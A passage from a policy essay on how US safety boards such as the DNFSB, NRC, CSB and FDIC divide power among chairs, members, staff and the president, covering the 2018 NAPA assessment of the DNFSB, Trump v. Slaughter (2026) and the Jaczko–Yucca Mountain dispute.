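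The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had a similar dispute in 2021. Its law is much clearer than the CSB's, because it puts the board in charge of managing the agency. In December, three of the four board members tried to issue a public request for information over the objection of the chair, Jelena McWilliams. The agency's general counsel refused to let them publish it in the Federal Register. McWilliams announced her resignation at the end of the month and left in February.

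OLC took up the question only after she had left. In the Justice Department's *Authority of a Majority of the FDIC Board to Present Items* (2022), it relied on the CSB opinion and concluded that a chair cannot stop a majority from bringing an item to a vote. It added that the board, not the chair or OLC, had final authority to interpret the FDIC's by-laws. At both agencies, the majority won the legal argument after the chair had stepped down as chair.

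Supporters of majority rule can reply that members have other ways of getting their way. Hill's colleagues publicised the dispute and appealed to the committees that controlled the agency's funding. The president's budget for 2001 requested $8 million for the CSB, half what Hill had wanted. A legal opinion also gives an agency's lawyers and staff a reason to follow the majority next time. The FDIC's general counsel told OLC in advance that the agency would follow its opinion.

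These means are slow, and they work best on budgets and other matters that outsiders can see. The chair needs less outside help because the staff already report to him. The 2000 opinion also did not end the trouble at the CSB, where GAO found in 2008 that problems in "governance, management, and oversight persist".

Phillips proposes that the chair keep managing the agency but that the members be able to overrule or demote him. This would give a board much the same power over its chair that directors have over a chief executive. At the CSB, this change would require an act of Congress because the law protects the chair's position.

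## The case for a professional staff with authority of its own

An agency's engineers have to keep producing findings while the chair and a majority of members fight over who is in charge. Supporters of staff authority argue that those findings should not depend on who is winning. Members serve for a few years, while many engineers stay longer and know the plants better. If members can reassign an engineer whose conclusions they dislike, the public cannot tell whether a report is based on the evidence or on the members' latest vote. Supporters therefore want the law to give the head of the staff defined powers that neither the chair nor the members can take back case by case.

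Such a law could protect a career official's authority to manage the staff and decide who works on what. It could also bar the members from changing or suppressing the staff's technical findings. Congress has given the DNFSB's head of staff much of this management authority but no control over the findings.

### What the statutes give the head of staff

Under the DNFSB's section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the chair "shall delegate" these functions to the executive director of operations:

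- the board's administrative work
- appointing and supervising employees, apart from the general counsel
- distributing work among employees and offices
- drafting the budget, any reorganisation of the offices, and the division of funds among purposes the board has approved

The statute says the chair "shall" delegate certain powers to the executive director, so the chair cannot choose to keep them. It also makes the director the senior employee for technical matters. Even so, the director reports to the chair and gets most of the job's powers from the chair rather than directly from Congress. The chair can dismiss the director if the board approves, and the provisions on the post set no fixed term and require no reason for a dismissal.

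They also leave the members free to decide any technical question. Under the U.S. Code, the board makes whatever recommendations it "determines are necessary" for safety. If its engineers conclude that a plutonium building could collapse in an earthquake, the executive director has to make sure every member knows about the finding, even if the chair would prefer to hide it. A majority that thinks the danger too remote to raise with the Secretary of Energy can still decline to send the finding or ask for a milder draft.

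The NRC's executive director is in much the same position under the 1980 reorganisation plan, except that the plan expressly lets the chair direct the work the chair has delegated. The DNFSB's law does not settle whether its chair can do this. But NRC employees have the right to take a critical safety problem directly to the commissioners, so an engineer there can bypass the chair and the executive director, though not the commission's majority. The DNFSB's staffing provisions contain no such right.

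In 2013 the DNFSB fired its general manager and demoted its technical director, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Vol. 25 No. 27*. Such decisions may be well deserved, but at a time of high tension the engineers may still read them as a warning. In 2015 Congress required the chair to get the board's approval before appointing or removing the senior employees for administration, legal work and technical matters. In 2019 Congress replaced the administrative and technical posts on that list with the new executive director, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

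The technical director, who leads the engineers, lost the protection of a board vote. The executive director now appoints and supervises the technical director, so the engineers have little protection if the executive director is weak.

### What the National Academy found in 2018

In March 2018, the DNFSB hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, to assess how the agency worked. The DNFSB then had four members, 94 staff and a budget of $31 million. For the resulting report, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018), a study team under a five-member panel reviewed documents, visited two nuclear sites and held more than 84 interviews. The team spoke to every board member and more than 45 employees, as well as Energy Department officials, contractors, congressional staff and watchdog groups.

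The panel found relations among the DNFSB's members "substantially dysfunctional". The members held three business meetings in 2017 and none in the first nine months of 2018. The federal Government in the Sunshine Act requires boards to deliberate in public, and the members mostly avoided this by voting in writing. In the first round of comments on a draft report, members could not see each other's comments. The technical staff then had to combine the comments, however much they conflicted. If the text changed substantially, it went through another round, and this process could take months.

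Staff had to accept every technically correct comment, even one that could change policy. In 2017 a member objected to a line in a proposed work plan about the safety of explosives, a subject the board had often examined. An employee warned that deleting the line would narrow the agency's jurisdiction and asked the members to settle the larger question. They declined to discuss it and insisted on the change. A later compromise tied the wording to one facility and left the question open. Because the members would not talk to one another, staff had to handle a policy dispute as an editing matter.

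Members also voted down several possible reviews because a colleague with different views had proposed them. After a review at Los Alamos raised concerns about waste disposal, a former chair suggested examining the subject across all the sites. The technical staff strongly supported the idea, but other members voted against it. Some items on approved work plans had waited three years or more, partly because members kept adding tasks. One added task was a review of safety requirements at the Savannah River Site. The staff found nothing substantial, but the members insisted that they finish the review, then refused to release the report because its findings were so minor.

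Some board members looked for allies among the staff, criticised employees whose information helped the other side, and went from office to office looking for an answer they liked. Others joined the engineers' review teams at nuclear sites, hoping to influence the outcome. The staff had previously written directly to lower-level Energy Department officials and resolved many problems without formal board action. By 2018 the members had taken over all formal communication with the department and wrote only to the Secretary and his immediate deputies.

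These are the strongest facts in favour of protecting the staff, though many come from employees who spoke off the record, so readers cannot check them. Other evidence supports the general picture. In the 2017 government-wide employee survey, the DNFSB ranked last among small agencies, and only 25 percent of respondents respected its senior leaders. Since 2012, 46 technical employees had left, 14 of them with doctorates.

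The extent of the harm to safety is harder to show. The board issued 31 formal recommendations between 1990 and 1994 but only two after 2012. Members told the study team that the agency had already dealt with the easier problems and had fewer staff to carry out reviews. Either could have reduced the number without any feud. The panel considered these explanations and still judged the agency's recent written contribution "negligible".

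In August 2018, while the panel was drafting its report, three of the four members voted to reorganise the agency. They planned to cut the authorised headquarters staff from 107 to 61 and add eight inspectors at the nuclear sites. They did not warn employees, and the panel found no detailed analysis to support the numbers. In September Congress barred the agency from spending money on the plan. The plan would also have created an executive director, who would have had a more senior title than the general manager but far fewer engineers and no power to stop the cuts.

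### A manager for the chair, or protection from the chair?

The panel made sixteen recommendations, one to the Energy Department and the rest to the DNFSB. It wanted new members, a common agenda, more open discussion and an end to the first round of blind comments. It wanted the staff to resolve problems at the lowest possible level and the members to keep to strategy and policy. It also called for an executive director to lead the whole staff, and for an open search that considered outside candidates.

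The panel still wanted the staff to answer to the chair. It hoped the chair could direct the agency through one person, the executive director. It complained that Congress had weakened the chair by involving the other members in senior appointments, and it urged the board to seek a change in the law. Its position was closer to Joseph Hendrie's 1979 plan for the NRC than to the idea of a staff that neither side can overrule. The panel wanted to keep the other members out of administration and paid less attention to what would happen if the chair interfered.

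Congress created the post of executive director in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. It accepted the panel's main idea but still required the board to approve the executive director's hiring and dismissal. It also required the chair to delegate authority to the executive director, which gave the post a stronger legal position than the panel had asked for.

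### The first executive director

Joel Spangenberg, the DNFSB's first executive director, left in August 2022 after less than two years. A year later, the inspector general that the DNFSB shares with the NRC finished a report on how the board had treated him. Barber (2024) described the findings in *DNFSB chair, members ‘undermined’ first exec director for safety watchdog*, after the inspector general's office released the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

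The inspector general found that the chair, Joyce Connery, had repeatedly left Spangenberg out of meetings with senior managers. He asked to join her frequent meetings with the general manager and the technical director, who both reported to him. She took the request as a sign of "distrust for me". Senior managers said she would not even let the two summarize the meetings for him. She and the board also turned down his request for more staff. She continued to sign decisions about remote work, some promotions, and some engineers' access to classified documents.

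The other two members at the time backed her. According to Exchange Monitor's coverage of the inspector general's public report of December 2023, the whole board kept dealing with routine business, and its meetings covered repairs to a conference room's heating and air conditioning. One senior manager told investigators that nuclear safety would come "about fourth on the list" of topics the board spent its time discussing. Connery and the other members blamed the slow change on inertia and comfort with past practice. That is plausible, since the board had run the agency for three decades without such a post and Spangenberg's time there coincided with the pandemic.

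The case is awkward for supporters of majority rule. In 2018 the members had been fighting one another and drawing the staff into their disputes. This time three members agreed and together kept work that Congress had told the chair to hand over, so a board vote could not have helped Spangenberg.

The law's wording did not help Spangenberg much either. A lawyer in the agency's general counsel's office told investigators that the delegation was mandatory and that the chair could not decide its scope. But Spangenberg reported to the official who was withholding his powers, and the statute gave him no way to claim them. He could try to persuade her, complain to the inspector general or leave. He left for a senior post at the Selective Service System, so the way the board treated him may not have been his only reason.

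The findings Barber reported show that a legal duty to delegate can go unmet for years when the person who owes the duty also supervises the person who should benefit from it. The findings concern meetings, hiring and signatures, and do not show that anyone altered a safety finding.

The post stayed empty for more than a year. In December 2023 Mary Buhler, a former chief financial officer of the Export-Import Bank, became the second executive director. Connery said the board had considered the inspector general's criticism when it chose her. On 4 January 2024 Connery signed a memorandum making the delegation that Congress had ordered just over four years earlier. It covered administration, certain budget work, and the appointment and supervision of employees outside the legal department.

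### GAO's review in 2025

GAO judged that by September 2025 the DNFSB had fully addressed 36 of the 41 recommendations it had received from the Academy, the inspector general and GAO's own earlier reviews. The other five all came from the Academy. The table gives GAO's judgement on each of the Academy's sixteen recommendations.

| Academy's recommendation | GAO's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Bring in new members | Partial |
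| 2. Agree on a mission, vision and principles | Full |
| 3. Define the board's jurisdiction and role | Full |
| 4. Deliberate and work as a team | Full |
| 5. Work more closely with Congress | Full |
| 6. Work more closely with Energy Department leaders | Full |
| 7. Engage with public interest groups | Full |
| 8. Respond to the DNFSB's efforts (for the Energy Department) | Outside the review |
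| 9. Give priority to strategic planning | Full |
| 10. Keep one agenda for members and staff | Full |
| 11. Return to a traditional division between members and staff | Partial |
| 12. Appoint an executive director of operations | Full |
| 13. Streamline procedures | Partial |
| 14. Improve internal communications | Partial |
| 15. Tie staffing plans to the agency's strategy | Partial |
| 16. Review staffing at the nuclear sites | Full |

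"Full" means that the DNFSB had taken every action the Academy listed under that heading, whether or not the action worked. GAO treats the twelfth recommendation as complete because the agency has filled the executive director's post and put the delegation in writing. The eleventh concerns the daily work of members and staff, which is changing more slowly. The board rewrote its procedures in December 2024 to separate the members' duties from the staff's, but officials still found it difficult to keep members informed without drawing them into everyday decisions.

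The agency's score for employee engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. The executive director may deserve some of the credit, but much else changed in those years. Every board member serving in 2018 has since left. The board has replaced the old comment process, relies less on written votes, and can now hold some discussions in private under a law that took effect in 2021.

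Buhler used her authority in August 2024 to reorganise the administrative offices, and she told all employees about the discussions with staff that had come first. Later reorganisations came with less explanation, and several officials said they left people unsettled. Other officials replied that these changes involved sensitive personnel matters. Staff can evidently find sudden reorganisations upsetting even when their own executive director is in charge.

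The new arrangement has also had an easier test because the DNFSB has not had five members since 2017 and has lacked a quorum for much of Buhler's time in the job. A full board with a determined majority would show more clearly whether her powers hold.

### Could a protected staff capture the board?

A staff that is independent of the members may end up controlling them. The public can hold the president and the Senate responsible for the members they choose, but nobody outside the agency confirms the engineers. If the members can't overrule the engineers' chief, the engineers can choose which hazards to study, present only the options they favour and wait for an unfriendly member's term to end.

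This danger can arise without a protective law, as the NRC's commissioners found in the 1970s, when staff offices settled proposals before showing them to the commission. The DNFSB's current rules on terms may make its members even more dependent on staff. Each term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, and a member can serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed him or her more than two years into the first. GAO found that the newest member had taken office nearly two years into a five-year term and could not serve another. That leaves little more than three years to learn the hazards of ten nuclear sites well enough to argue with engineers who have spent their careers on them.

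Some of the evidence from 2018 supports the worry. Staff told the National Academy of Public Administration that board members suspected them of designing work plans to fill their own time and divert the agency from the board's priorities. The study team could not confirm the suspicion, but it found that some senior executives had been openly contemptuous of the members. The team interviewed far more employees than members, and employees have less reason to dwell on their own part in a conflict.

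Defenders of a strong staff offer several safeguards. The Academy's panel wanted the staff to carry out reviews without interference, but under a single agency-wide work plan that put the members' priorities into effect. Members would add tasks only for emergencies and new developments. Once a review was finished, they would decide how much weight to give its findings and what to do about them.

In November 2018 the inspector general proposed, as a further check, that members explain their reasons to the staff when they vote against its opinion on a technical matter, abstain, or propose extra work. In 2021 the inspector general also asked the members to give clearer priorities early in each year's planning. The DNFSB has adopted both ideas, according to GAO, which relied on the inspector general's tracking.

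Requiring board members to give reasons when they overrule a staff finding seems a better safeguard than letting them easily dismiss the executive director. The power to dismiss the director without giving a reason is a strong defence against capture, but it also gives the director cause to avoid findings the members dislike. If members can overrule a finding but must give reasons, the decision stays with the people the president appointed, and the engineers learn whether they were overruled on the evidence or on policy. The weakness of this rule is that it exists only in the agency's procedures, which a later board can change.

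Publication could also protect staff findings. Inspectors stationed at five nuclear sites write one-page weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The agency posts both online. Energy Department officials, contractors and watchdog groups read the weekly reports closely, and the department and its contractors told the Academy's team that the reports helped get problems fixed. The department and contractors can also object to topics in a draft before it is published. The board publishes every weekly report under its own policy, not under the statute's provisions on staff. Congress could make publication a statutory requirement, with an exception for classified material, and leave the board in sole charge of formal recommendations. The board could then no longer withhold an inspector's unclassified warning from the public, even if a majority refused to act on it.

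## The case for a single head who answers to the president

Abolishing the board would end quarrels between a chair and the other members. A single administrator would run the staff, decide policy and take the blame for mistakes. Some people want this because they think one manager would do the job better than five. Others argue that under the Constitution, anyone who carries out federal law works for the president, who must be free to dismiss them. Congress can accept or ignore the management argument, but the constitutional argument, which the Supreme Court accepted in June 2026, limits what Congress may do.

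### One administrator for nuclear safety

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, thought the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. The commission found little sign of improvement despite repeated criticism from inside and outside the agency. Its *Report Of The President's Commission* recommended abolishing the NRC's five-member commission and creating a new independent agency within the executive branch, headed by one administrator.

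Reactor operator training shows the kind of failure that worried the commission. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the operators at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing exams. But the exams put little emphasis on understanding how a reactor works, and the instructors had no more formal education than their students. A single administrator could have changed the exams without persuading colleagues, but would still have needed to notice that the exams were inadequate.

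An NRC assessment pointed out that, with a single administrator, five people would no longer make the final decisions on licences and rules. Companies might find one administrator easier to deal with. However, if the administrator made the final decisions on licences, the limits on private contact with the parties to a case might keep that person away from the industry.

President Carter expected Congress to reject a single administrator. GAO also considered one but preferred a stronger chair. Congress had limited the number of seats any one party could hold in order to "maintain political balance", according to the Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, and a single administrator could not provide that balance.

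In a report on the NRC under Gregory Jaczko, the House Oversight Committee (2011) wrote that Congress "never intended that commercial nuclear power be regulated by a single individual". The report is weak evidence of what Congress thought under Carter, because the committee wrote it three decades after the Three Mile Island accident. But the claim is consistent with the law that Congress had passed in 1974 and chose to keep.

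The idea still has supporters. A writer in City Journal proposes replacing the NRC's commission with one administrator who reports to the Secretary of Energy. The writer blames the agency's structure for a culture that puts process before results, and argues that delays leave Americans relying on plants designed before the internet while Canada, Britain and China assess newer designs on their merits.

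The article quotes the Kemeny Commission, but the commission wanted an independent agency. The case for one manager does not require putting the regulator under the energy secretary. Because the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, that arrangement would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The rule from 1935

For 91 years, the main legal support for independent agencies was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of its members, William Humphrey, without giving a cause. The law allowed removal only for certain causes, such as neglect of duty, and Congress later listed the same causes for the CSB, NRC and NTSB. Humphrey died soon after he was fired, and the executor of his estate sued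 for his pay.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It treated the FTC differently because it saw the agency's work as partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial". In the Court's view, the FTC filled in the details of a law for Congress, helped the courts, and exercised "no part of the executive power". Congress later created dozens of agencies whose members had similar protection from removal.

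In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

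### How the majority reached its answer

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. His argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Its authors had watched state governors struggle with councils that could block them. Alexander Hamilton warned that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".
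2. The president needs officers to help him, and they use his power rather than their own. If they could defy him and keep their jobs, he would no longer control that power.
3. The first Congress accepted this in 1789. The House deleted a clause that appeared to give the president the power to dismiss the foreign secretary, and substituted wording that assumed he already had it. *Myers* later confirmed the principle.
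4. The Court had since abandoned the reasoning in *Humphrey's*. It had classed lawsuits to enforce the law and rules that bind private parties as executive work. In 1988 it acknowledged that even the FTC's powers of 1935 were at least partly executive.
5. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. This is all executive work, so the president may dismiss its members at will.

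Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it designed independent agencies. Roberts replied that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more dependent on Congress. He also rejected her proposal that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal, because he thought it would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency and much of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

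### What the dissent gets right

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that there is only one president but denied that he must therefore have unlimited power to fire people. The Constitution explicitly mentions removal only in its provisions on impeachment, and Parliament had often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials. Hamilton, who argued for a single president, also wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint".

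Roberts answered that Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the president's power. That is possible, but Joseph Story, an early Supreme Court justice, read Hamilton's sentence as denying an unlimited removal power. Story's reading makes it harder to argue that the question was settled from the start.

Sotomayor also cited the long practice of creating commissions with this protection, which Congress had done since 1887 and more than a dozen presidents had accepted. Roberts replied that long use does not make a practice lawful. The Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983, although Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years. Sotomayor distinguished that case because the veto conflicted with the Constitution's explicit rules on how Congress makes laws, and she found no comparable text on removal.

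Her argument about what Congress had agreed to is harder to answer. Congress gave these agencies broad powers because it believed the president would not fully control them. Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared this concern. The agencies can still write rules and decide cases, but the president now controls the people who do so. If Congress tries to take those powers back, he can veto the bill. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit the powers Congress can give agencies.

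Sotomayor added that government needs continuity and impartiality as well as accountability to the president. Both matter for safety, since a nuclear plant can operate through several presidencies. Presidents could already influence independent agencies in other ways, including by choosing many of their chairs and shaping their budgets.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court declined to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continued. A federal housing official had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The vote was five to four, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court held that Cook must have notice of the charges and a chance to respond. Trump can try to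 remove her again if he follows that process.

Lawyers give different reasons for the exception. DLA Piper reads the Court as holding that the Federal Reserve does not exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), written for members of Congress, attributes the exception to the bank's "distinct historical tradition". In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Gibson Dunn, quotes *Cook* on the Federal Reserve's "unique historical status and role".

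None of the four agencies compared here has a comparable predecessor from the country's early years, but a safety board with no power to give orders might still qualify if the exception depends on the kind of power a body holds. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could draw a clear line, since the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

### Which safety bodies lose their protection

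The NRC almost certainly exercises what Roberts called executive power, because it writes binding rules, decides who may run a reactor and penalises companies that break the rules. The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service thinks similar protections against removal at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing".

Boards that only investigate and recommend have a better argument for independence from the president. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress make laws. The recommendations of the CSB and the NTSB fit that description better than the FTC's orders do.

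Other parts of the opinion weaken the case for these boards' independence. Roberts called both investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive". He would let Congress set up independent agencies to help with its own work, but accident boards send many of their recommendations to companies and executive agencies. Sotomayor listed the CSB beside the NRC among the agencies that might lose their independence.

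Roberts left only a possible exception from *Humphrey's*, for an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power". The CSB may not qualify because it wrote the binding rule on reporting accidental releases, although the EPA enforces it. Congress could strengthen the board's claim to protection by moving that rule to the EPA and having the board report mainly to Congress, but the courts might still treat accident investigation as executive work.

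The DNFSB had less formal protection to lose because no clause restricts the removal of its members. It does not regulate private companies, but its advice to the Secretary of Energy looks more like help for the executive branch than for Congress. Gorsuch noted that some agencies without removal clauses had still worked independently in practice. Those agencies can no longer count on presidents to respect that custom.

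On 30 June, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case brought by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides disputes over federal employment. An appeals court had ruled in December 2025 that the president could dismiss that board's members without cause, as DLA Piper noted. Because the case involved a tribunal, it does not settle whether the president can dismiss accident investigators without cause. The firm expects lower courts to decide agency by agency.

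The ruling may eventually affect the staff too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court did not decide whether the president has that power. If later rulings grant it, Congress could not shield an agency's executive director or chief engineer from the president's control.

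### Power over members and power among them

*Slaughter* concerns who can dismiss an agency's members. It does not transfer their votes to the chair or require Congress to replace them with one administrator. Five commissioners whom the president can fire satisfy the constitutional argument as well as the single head the Kemeny Commission wanted.

Roberts noted that the Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law in force, although that question was not before it in *Slaughter*. If courts do the same with the NRC's statute, its commissioners will keep their equal authority and their right to information, and a majority will still be able to overrule the chair. Congress can still change how they divide their work. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum or supermajority rules as a partial substitute for removal protection.

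The members' legal powers will matter less, though, if the president can fire members for using them. Suppose the NRC's chair wants to relax a safety rule and loses by three votes to two. The president could dismiss two of the three opponents. The chair would then win by two votes to one, and the commission would still have the three members it needs for a quorum. If the opponents expected this, one of them might vote with the chair to avoid being dismissed.

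This would also defeat the limit on seats held by one party. Sotomayor warned that a president could dismiss every member of the other party, or everyone except the chair. The FTC had two members when she wrote.

### The NRC since 2025

The White House tightened its control of the NRC well before the Court's ruling. Camacho (2026) described the changes in *How the NRC lost its independence*, for E&E News. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews rules. The NRC now publishes a draft rule only after it and the office agree on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides.

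Another order, which the Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) dates to 23 May, directed the NRC to completely revise its regulations, reorganise and adopt 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. In June Trump fired Chris Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had criticised cuts to the federal workforce. By February 2026 the commission had a three-to-two Republican majority and a new chair, Ho Nieh.

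The administration also gained influence over the staff. The NRC fired its executive director of operations and promoted Michael King to the job. David Taggart, who had been acting general counsel at the Energy Department, took the same post at the NRC. He and King sit with an Energy Department lawyer, Seth Cohen, on a committee that recommends changes to the agency.

Even Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had wanted the NRC to relax safety standards she considered excessive, reportedly objected to the new arrangement. Three people told Camacho that at a White House meeting, the president's personnel director made clear to Caputo that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was in charge. She resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Two Energy Department officials said that Adam Blake, the administration's representative at the NRC, had not told commissioners how to vote on any particular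 item.

Defenders of these changes say that regulation has held back nuclear power for decades. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, supports the May order and says it had sought major reform for more than ten years. The Breakthrough Journal points out that presidents and Congress have always influenced the commission, but argues that the NRC should be free from outsiders who undercut its work, including presidential administrations.

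There is some support for the claim that reform has made the NRC more efficient. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, found real gains. It also warned that careless changes could damage the agency's independence and public confidence, which it describes as essential to the industry's growth.

White House review has slowed at least one rule. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion, a different nuclear process from the one in today's power plants. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there when Camacho wrote in February 2026. The NRC had also lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year, which will make shorter deadlines harder to meet.

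Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. They spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check how they knew. David Wright, who had chaired the NRC, told senators that Cohen expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs approved by the Energy and Defense departments. Wright said he had refused. An unnamed person familiar with the meeting said Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

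Guidance from January 2026 lets NRC staff observe those departments' reviews and raise safety questions early, while the NRC remains the commercial regulator. Steve Burns, a former chair, called this a "good thing" but wanted to see how the agency handled designs the departments had already approved. Its handling of those designs would be better evidence than the personnel changes, which show who has influence but not whether the NRC has approved anything unsafe.

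It is also uncertain how many more plants would be built if a president sped up licensing, because companies would still need investors. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance for much of the shortage of new construction.

Closer presidential control should at least make it clear whom to blame for a bad safety rule, but the White House and the NRC now settle their differences before the public sees a draft. Burns said this had made the process less transparent. If the NRC published its original draft beside the version the White House approved, voters could see what the White House had changed.

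## Can members decide if the chair controls what reaches them?

A president can now control a commission by dismissing its members, and a chair can gain some of the same control by deciding what members learn and when. GAO's J. Dexter Peach played down this danger in 1980 because he thought the commissioners' right to information would protect them. But when Gregory Jaczko chaired the NRC from 2009 to 2012, he and the four other commissioners came into open conflict over what he had told them, even though he had a legal duty to keep them informed.

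Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, investigated Jaczko twice. In June 2011 he reported on the decision to stop reviewing a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A year later he reported on the response to the Fukushima accident, the handling of staff papers and Jaczko's treatment of colleagues.

### The halt to the Yucca Mountain review

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act names Yucca Mountain as the only candidate site for a permanent store of highly radioactive waste. It gives the NRC three years to decide on an application to build there. The NRC accepted the Energy Department's application in September 2008, and its staff began writing a multi-volume safety evaluation report on the design.

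The Obama administration then turned against the site, and in March 2010 the Energy Department asked to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board refused, and the commissioners began reviewing that decision in August. The application remained pending during their review.

On 30 September Congress passed a stopgap spending law that generally required agencies to continue their 2010 projects at 2010 levels. Four days later, senior NRC officials told the staff to follow the agency's 2011 budget proposal for Yucca Mountain instead. Congress had not passed that proposal, which provided for "orderly closure" of the work. The instruction came from Jaczko's office, and he soon ordered the staff to stop writing the safety evaluation. Key parts were nearly finished, according to Government Executive's *IG report criticizes NRC chairman over Yucca Mountain decision process* (2011).

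Jaczko relied on the chair's control of spending under the 1980 reorganisation plan, and the NRC's general counsel supported him. Bell agreed that Jaczko had this authority. Bell's team interviewed 39 people under oath and found no illegal conduct and no sign that President Obama had personally asked Jaczko to stop the review.

But Bell also found that Jaczko "was not forthcoming" with the other commissioners about his plan. Bell's testimony, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012), shows how much the commissioners' knowledge varied:

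- William Ostendorff learned from Jaczko on 1 October that the memorandum would start closing the review. He told Jaczko not to issue it.
- William Magwood told Jaczko he would not support a sudden end to the waste programme. By Magwood's account, Jaczko assured him that nobody expected one.
- Kristine Svinicki had no direct conversation with Jaczko about the memorandum before it went out. Her staff objected the next day.

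Jaczko told the executive director of operations that all the commissioners knew about the memorandum and supported it. When Magwood later accused Jaczko of misleading him, Jaczko replied, "You should have asked," according to the Lincoln Daily News. He told Magwood that he would never have gone ahead unless Magwood and the fourth commissioner, George Apostolakis, had agreed to support the guidance. Magwood strongly disputed that he had agreed to a shutdown.

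A staff memorandum of February 2011 updated the commissioners on the closure of the Yucca Mountain review but left out who had decided to end it. Janet Kotra, a senior project manager who had worked full time on Yucca Mountain since 1993, objected to the memorandum. She said she "could not include a declarative sentence" stating that the chairman had ordered the staff to end the review.

Under the 1980 plan, the commission's majority decides whether a doubtful matter is policy or administration, but it can do so only if its members realise that there is a doubtful matter to decide. Jaczko evidently knew that this one was doubtful. He told the executive director that some commissioners might disagree and "try to make it a policy issue". The executive director had already warned him that the commission needed to see the memorandum. Bell told Congress that he considered it a policy matter.

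Republicans in Congress pressed Bell on how Jaczko could have acted lawfully if he had failed to inform his colleagues. Bell thought Jaczko had the power to order the work stopped. But when the subcommittee's chairman asked whether strategically withholding information was consistent with keeping the commission fully informed, Bell said it did not appear to be. His evidence therefore clears Jaczko of misusing the budget but not of neglecting his duty to inform the other commissioners.

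In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko said Bell's conclusions reaffirmed that he had acted within "established law, guidance, and my authorities as Chairman". Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that Congress had vindicated Jaczko by later providing $10 million to close out the review. The funding suggests that Jaczko had judged the budget correctly and that the review might have ended anyway, but it does not excuse leaving his colleagues to find out afterwards.

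### Why the members did not reverse him

Secrecy helps explain why the commissioners did not block Jaczko's memorandum before it went out, but not why they failed to overrule it. On 6 October, two days after it was issued, Ostendorff sent his colleagues an action memorandum, a written proposal that any commissioner can put to a vote. He proposed that the staff keep working on the safety evaluation. Two commissioners chose not to vote, so he had no majority and Jaczko's order stood.

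One possible reason is political pressure. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), Jaczko's chief of staff suggested to Magwood, a Democrat, that a vote for the proposal might leak and look like disloyalty to the administration. The committee's Republican majority staff wrote the report, and its tone is hostile throughout, but it draws on 15 transcribed interviews and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

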